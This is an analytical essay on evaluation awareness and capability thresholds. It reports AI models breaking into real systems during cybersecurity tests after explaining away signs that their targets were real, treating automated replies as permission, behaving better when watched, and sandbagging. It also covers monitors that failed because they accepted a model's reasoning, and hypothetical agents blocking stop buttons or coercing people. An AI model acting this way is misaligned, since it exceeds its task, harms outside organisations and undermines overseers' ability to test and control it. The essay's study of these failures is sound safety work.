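These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking, which would make it look safer in tests than it is. Anthropic didn't decide which runs would contain which statement, so something else in a run might have led the model both to call the scenario real and to blackmail the executive. A better experiment would change the evidence that the situation is real, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's actions change.

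Developers now treat evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as a limit on what their tests can show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider this evidence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

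Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Exercises that reached the real internet

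The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a test. Yudkowsky had warned that a planner becomes as dangerous as an agent if someone gives it the real world as its hypothetical, and this happened by accident in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's July review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and didn't limit where the models could look. However, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and in six runs models gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

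| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it did when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | Continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Explained the signs away and continued |
| An internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet, including targets meant for other competitors | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

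The Opus 4.7 case began because the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In two of the four runs, the model correctly concluded that the company existed, but then reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and so was mistaken about what it had permission to do.

Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It later concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When security scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

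In July Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew part of that conclusion and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. In August the company had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

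### Changing the evidence

To test the new explanation, Anthropic's researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence as real, but the preceding conversation led it to interpret the evidence differently.

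The researchers then ran the experiment that the 2025 study lacked. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the latest evidence to make the internet look more real or more simulated. When the model was about to commit to publishing the software, evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to say that the target might be real, raising the share of runs in which it did so from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

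That result suggests that saying it was in a simulation wasn't what allowed the model to continue. But the model did respond to evidence that the target was real. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, it never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model may have carried on whenever the evidence left any room to call the target simulated, which would fit both results.

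How long the model had been pursuing a plan also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Without a reminder, the model never stopped in these runs.

The internal research model responded more to what it wrote about whether the target was real. When Anthropic replayed it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been lucky. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced this to zero. But when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance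 of stopping within 100 actions. But it might never stop if the same reasoning kept leading it to the same conclusion.

This model behaved very differently when researchers told it that it could end a broken exercise without a penalty. It then ended the exercise every time, within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. This supports Anthropic's view that the drive to finish the task was part of the cause, and it suggests that giving models this permission would be a simple way to improve such exercises.

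These experiments have limits. The researchers edited only part of each transcript, so a model may have continued partly because the earlier text already contained harmful actions. They also used other language models to classify most of the responses. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

Tools for examining the models' internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool is known to produce false descriptions, and Anthropic doesn't treat its output as decisive.

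### What the models said they would do

Asking a model what it would do in a situation is an easy way to predict its behaviour, if the answers are reliable. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, it indicated that it wouldn't proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those 225 it still continued its task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

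Most of these responses aren't strictly contradictory. "If the target were real, I would stop" can be true of a model that calls the target simulated and continues. It seems to have been true of this model, which stopped in every run that began with a statement that the target was real. The model had a good instruction for real targets, but it kept classifying real targets as simulated and following the instruction for those instead. Asking the model what it would do tests only the instruction, so it doesn't detect the misclassification.

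Mythos 5's answers were less consistent. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it said it wouldn't act against a real target, then put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

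The stated audience also affected Mythos 5's answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Changes in wording affected the answers too. This makes it risky to base a safety claim on one question asked one way.

Having another system read the model's reasoning also does little to help if that system accepts the same premise. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught two of the three incidents it examined in depth, but would have missed the third, which involved Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

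### Similar behaviour in a simulation

Agents also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an AISI cybersecurity test, but nobody had told these agents that the internet was unavailable. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the actions, AISI had enabled live internet access so that agents could download tools. The instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify what internet use was allowed. In its first report, AISI called the evidence "mixed" on how far the agent had understood that its actions were real. So this kind of failure can happen without a false statement about the internet, though unclear instructions may contribute to it.

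In September 2026 AISI published tests that looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. A run counted as a complete attack if the model inserted malicious code into software outside the exercise, which other people would then use. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made an unauthorized approach look more attractive.

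AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the exercise to named local systems. Even so, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, according to Help Net Security. It justified some of its actions as not dangerous or not forbidden, Punto Informatico reports.

Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission offers little protection if the model treats an uninformative answer as consent.

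AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these tests, because the model may have acted differently after noticing that its environment was artificial. The rewritten instructions ruled out the attack whether or not the targets were real, so a model that correctly recognised the simulation would still have broken them by attacking invented developers, even if it harmed nobody. The tests therefore give fairly direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra sometimes exceeds the limits of its task, and weaker evidence about how often it would attack real people. AISI says only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

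Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took the action, they first stated that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would have stopped at a real target from one that calls every target simulated.

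## What a hypothetical plan shows about capability thresholds

Developers must judge how dangerous a model is before they release it, and most of their evidence comes from situations that aren't real. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Suppose a model reads a description of an invented company's computer network and returns a sound plan for taking control of it. This raises three separate dangers. The plan might help a person who carries it out, the model might be able to carry it out itself, and the model might do such a thing when nobody has asked. The plan is much better evidence for some of these dangers than for others.

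### Helping, doing and doing unasked

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a plan raises a person's chance of success. It equals $s_1-s_0$, where $s_1$ is their chance with the plan and $s_0$ is their chance with the sources they already had. An expert who reads the plan can judge whether it would work if carried out competently, but can't learn $s_0$ from the plan alone. If the same plan is in every textbook, the uplift is zero. A clumsy plan may give a lot of uplift if it includes one fact the reader couldn't have found elsewhere. The direct way to measure uplift is to let some people use the model, give others only their usual sources, and compare the two groups' success rates.

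To carry out the plan, a model must also notice and repair steps that fail. If each of a plan's 20 steps works 95% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time. A model that catches and repairs half of the failures succeeds about 60% of the time with the same plan. Reading the plan doesn't reveal this difference, so testers have to give the model tools and let it attempt the whole task.

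Because the model wrote the plan on request, the plan is almost no evidence of what the model would do unasked. A model that would never attack anyone and a model waiting for an opportunity to attack could both write it. If they are equally likely to do so, then by Bayes' rule the plan doesn't change the odds of which kind of model wrote it. Tests where the instructions don't ask for an attack, or forbid one, provide better evidence, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently from usual.

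| Danger | Most direct evidence | What a good hypothetical plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps a person | A trial that compares people with and without the model | The advice could work, but people may have managed without it |
| The model can act alone | Complete attempts with tools in a realistic setting | The model has one useful part of the ability |
| The model acts unasked | Its behaviour when the instructions don't call for the action | Very little |

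A model that can carry out an attack alone also gives enormous help to anyone who can use it, since that person only has to ask. But a model can help people without being able to act on its own, and it can also try something nobody asked for and lack the ability to finish it.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has a "High" and a "Critical" level for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025 and still applied its thresholds in September 2026, although Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

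A model reaches the High level for weapons if its advice gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical level if its advice can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production process itself once someone connects it to equipment.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mainly concern what a model can do by itself. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to "devise and execute" new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. This is the closest the framework comes to mentioning planning. Read literally, that condition excludes a model that only plans hypothetically, because the model doesn't execute its plans. But the short loop that turns a planner into an agent could carry them out, so testers who test without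 the loop would underestimate what other people could do with the same model.

OpenAI puts most of the behaviour that nobody asked for in "research categories", which do not yet meet its criteria for full thresholds. These categories include undermining safeguards and resisting shutdown while acquiring resources. If a model has long-range autonomy and has reached High or Critical in another area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning aims that differ from those its developers intended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations, lists loss of control as one of the main risks.

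Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reaches the higher one if it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Here "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is two years earlier.

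Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers sabotage by misaligned systems. A system reaches this threshold when it is heavily relied on, has extensive access to sensitive assets, and has a moderate capacity for goal-directed work and subterfuge. The sabotage must be serious enough to raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Since access is part of the definition, a company can push an unchanged model over the threshold by giving it a new job. A hypothetical planner with no such access would stay below the threshold even if its plans were excellent.

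Anthropic recommends that a developer whose system reaches this point make a strong argument that the system won't carry out such sabotage. The evidence can be that the model couldn't do it unnoticed, isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage, or would be stopped by restrictions and monitoring. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it regardless of what its competitors do. It has separately committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

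Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) defines its thresholds for both weapons and cyberattacks by uplift compared with a world without generative AI. It also has a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, the only threshold from the three developers that names instrumental reasoning, which means working out how to achieve a goal. A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" let it learn enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

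This threshold concerns only a model's abilities. Google DeepMind considers the model's inclinations afterwards and may accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous ones. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

| | Advice | Autonomous action | Unasked action | Mention of planning |
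|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with weapons for novices and experts | Weapons production, cyberattacks, AI research | Mostly in research categories | "Devise and execute" attack strategies |
| Anthropic | Two levels of help with weapons | Automated research | Sabotage by misaligned systems | Goal-directed operation |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift with weapons and cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Ability to evade oversight | Instrumental reasoning, by name |

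All three developers also have a threshold for automating AI research, but their tests differ. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. OpenAI's Critical level can be met by a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A well-written research proposal for a hypothetical laboratory would provide very little of the evidence needed to show that a model had met any of these tests.

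None of these developers treats writing a good plan as a threshold in itself, which seems right because a plan leaves so much open. Hypothetical plans could be most useful for Google DeepMind's stealth level, which concerns what a model can work out. A tester could describe an imaginary company that monitors its AI system and ask how the system might copy a file without anyone noticing. A workable plan would be direct evidence of part of the ability the threshold describes.

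How much weight a plan deserves also depends on the standard of proof. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this threshold as the ability, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A good plan would rarely be enough to support a conclusion like September's, but it could help justify one like August's, because it removes one reason to think the model is incapable.

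### From the plan to the result

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested how much advice helps novices do hands-on laboratory work. Some of the 153 participants had help from mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish. But it had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate.

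Counting only people who finish can also hide progress along the way. If novices succeed at each of five tasks 57% of the time, about 6% will complete all five. If a model raises their success rate on every task to 62%, about 9% will complete all five, which is only two or three more people in a group of 77. The result is useful evidence that good answers on a screen didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about people who already have laboratory skills and lack only a plan.

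The model can carry out computer attacks itself. AISI built a simulated 32-step network attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

If every step were equally likely to succeed and any failure ended the attempt, each step would have to work 96.3% of the time for 30% of attempts to finish, and 98.4% of the time for 60% to finish. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the rate of complete attacks, and someone grading written plans would almost certainly miss that gain. The comparison is uncertain, because two equally good versions, each finishing 45% of the time on average, would show a gain of three or more completed attacks by chance about one time in eight.

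A plan is also harder to turn into action in a laboratory than on a computer network. In the laboratory, novices had to turn written advice into skilled movements and recognise when an experiment was going wrong. On a network, the model can issue the commands it writes and read the responses. A good plan for attacking an invented network is therefore much stronger evidence that the model could carry it out than a good laboratory plan would be. It still doesn't show how the model would perform against people defending a real company.

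### Why a failed plan proves little

One success shows that a model can do something in a given setting, but failures don't show that it can't, because they could be due to chance alone. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

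The testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance. Google DeepMind tries to give models extra computing power and suitable scaffolding, meaning programs that supply things like tools and memory. It argues that tests have to be conservative because other people may try much harder than the testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does and can look at its own progress for evidence.

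A model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". OpenAI proposes either testing in a way that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real abilities. A failed plan is then the least informative kind of result, because a weak model and a capable one that is holding back could write the same plan.

Even an honest and capable system may be unable to write the plan that testers want. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) imagined a search through all possible plans for curing cancer. Nate Soares pointed out in a comment that a complete plan for something this complicated would be far too large to write in advance, because it would have to cover what to do after every possible result of every experiment. Ten experiments in a row, with three possible results each, have 59,049 different sequences of results.

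A system that can act doesn't need all of those branches, because it can run an experiment, look at the result, and then plan the next one. It has to deal with ten results rather than tens of thousands of sequences. Asking it to write out the whole plan first can make it look much less capable than it is. A short plan may also make it look more capable than it is, by leaving out the steps where things usually go wrong.

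Failure becomes better evidence as testers rule out these explanations. They can run many attempts, provide good tools, train the model on the task, and check whether it also fails at the individual steps. If it does, they can explain the failure as well as measure it. Anthropic expects the case that a model won't commit sabotage to rest heavily on the model's limitations at first, when the risk is only just plausible, and to need other kinds of evidence as models improve.

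### Where danger begins

Even with perfect tests, someone has to decide how hard a task can get before a system that does it is dangerous. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2021. Ngo asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could get before it would decide to take over.

Yudkowsky said that the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein mattered in this case, although he usually regards it as tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. He thought a system at the lower level that had learned only subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had shaped human brains very little for science, and that it should therefore be much easier to build a system that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at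 taking over the world.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said that anyone who didn't know what the two skills have in common would overestimate how far the science could go without the rest. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system would also be good at driving blue cars, without being trained on them.

In January 2022, in the discussion of Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, solving AI alignment, and taking over the galaxy. The argument that a search for good plans leads to a dangerous agent has the same form for all of them. It clearly fails for chess, because chess programs exist and are harmless. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked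 what made curing cancer more like that than like chess.

The commenter DaemonicSigil answered that safety depends mainly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a large company is hard and involves the real world at every stage, so it probably requires a dangerous system. Ngo accepted most of this but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty, rather than with systems that can do tasks half as hard or only with those that can do tasks ten times as hard.

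DaemonicSigil conceded that nobody knows exactly where the capability threshold lies, but had the intuition that any system able to do a hard enough task could also think of betraying its makers. A program might earn a billion dollars just by trading shares well, but one that had to develop a product and beat established competitors would be close to realising that it could outwit people in general. DaemonicSigil put the threshold at this realisation, but allowed that a system past it might still be too weak to win.

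One problem with this answer is that planning against people doesn't require much intelligence. The factory planner discussed earlier needs only a few lines of arithmetic to find that locking the door keeps people away from its stop button. It can do this because its world model includes the people and the button. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in the same discussion. A chess program causes no trouble because its search includes only chess moves, whereas a person with the same task might buy a better chess program or look for resources. So DaemonicSigil's point about isolation seems stronger than the one about difficulty.

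Ngo replied to Mowshowitz that a highly capable agent would do undesirable things when given almost any task, so this tells us little about the *first* system able to do a particular task. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at seizing power than at science. He contrasted them with humans, who took over the world long ago but still haven't solved the Riemann hypothesis, which he explained by saying that human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. On this view there is no single threshold of difficulty, since a system can be much more capable in one area than in the other.

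A system's ability to find a harmful plan, its ability to carry the plan out, and its inclination to try can each change at a different level of difficulty. Separating these dangers resolves part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars is a good argument that the ability to plan around people will come with other abilities, but not that the inclination to carry out harmful plans will. By 2026, Astra had met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and had sometimes attacked targets outside its task in simulations, yet OpenAI was still able to test it and add safeguards. This fits a gradual increase in danger better than a sudden one, though it doesn't rule out a sudden change in more capable systems.

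Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits could rise as safeguards improve. This gives Ngo's question a practical answer by placing the line where supervision stops working.

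To compare models, OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Calculating perplexity takes little compute and doesn't depend on choosing a dangerous task. But a model has the same perplexity whether someone uses it only to write hypothetical plans or runs it as an agent, so the other evaluations would have to detect that difference.

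### Stopping an agent whose plans look too good

Holtman builds a capability threshold into the agent itself. His stop-button agent already calculates the expected score of its best plan, $\mathcal{U}_p$, in order to choose what to do. An interlock compares this number with a maximum that the engineer has set, and stops the agent when

$$\mathcal{U}_p>U_{\max}.$$

The interlock is meant to catch a rapid increase in power, when the agent might start to innovate too fast for anyone to reach the button. Holtman measures power by the ability to achieve goals, whether that ability comes from intelligence, resources or something else. The interlock therefore doesn't depend on why the agent's prospects have improved.

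Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips per step and plans 10 steps ahead, so its projected score is 100. The engineer sets the maximum at 150. The agent then works out how to build a much faster machine. Building it would take two steps, and it would make 40 paperclips in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 320. This is above the maximum, so the interlock stops the agent before it starts building, without anyone having to read the plan or understand the machine.

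The interlock can also catch a harmful plan, but only if the agent expects the plan to go very well. Suppose the agent considers blocking the stop button and forcing people to make paperclips, which would yield 1,000 paperclips if it worked and none if it failed.

| Estimated chance that coercion works | Projected score of coercion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | The agent prefers its ordinary work, which scores 100 |
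| 12% | 120 | The agent starts the coercion, and the interlock does nothing |
| 50% | 500 | The interlock stops the agent |

The dangerous range is 10% to 15%, where coercion beats ordinary work but stays under the maximum. Holtman describes the same two outcomes. In the lucky case, the agent is so confident that the interlock stops it before its first move. In the unlucky case, the agent has become unsafe.

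Lowering the maximum to 105 would shrink the dangerous range to between 10% and 10.5%. But then a new supplier who raised ordinary production by 6% would also shut down the factory. The engineer also has to recalibrate the maximum whenever the scoring changes. If she lets the agent plan 20 steps ahead instead of 10, its projected score doubles to 200 even though it has gained no power.

Some scores barely rise even when an agent becomes much more powerful. If an agent gets 1 when the medicine crosses the river and 0 when it doesn't, and it already expects to succeed 95% of the time, its projected score can rise by only 0.05. An agent that had learned to control the ferry company, the police and the bridge would have a projected score barely higher than one that had found a slightly more reliable van. The interlock works best with scores that can still rise a lot, which conflicts with Holtman's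 own suggestion of capping the paperclip count to reduce the reward for tampering.

The calculation also relies on the agent's own predictions. If the agent overestimates a harmless plan, the interlock stops it unnecessarily, which reduces production but does no other harm. An underestimate is worse. If coercion really has a 50% chance of working and the agent estimates 12%, the agent will start and the interlock will allow it. And because a real planner searches only some of the possible plans, it may take a step that looks ordinary and stop only after discovering what that step has made possible.

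The agent has no direct reason to keep its estimate low, because its planning world also leaves out this interlock. Developers have no comparable number for a language model. They could ask it how likely its plan is to succeed, but a sandbagging model could give a low figure.

Stopping the agent may also come too late if it has already built a sub-agent. Suppose it builds one that will add 20 paperclips. The agent's projected score rises from 100 to 120, which is below the maximum, so the interlock doesn't stop it. If the sub-agent later finds the faster machine, the main agent's projected score will jump and it may stop, but a sub-agent without an interlock will keep making paperclips.
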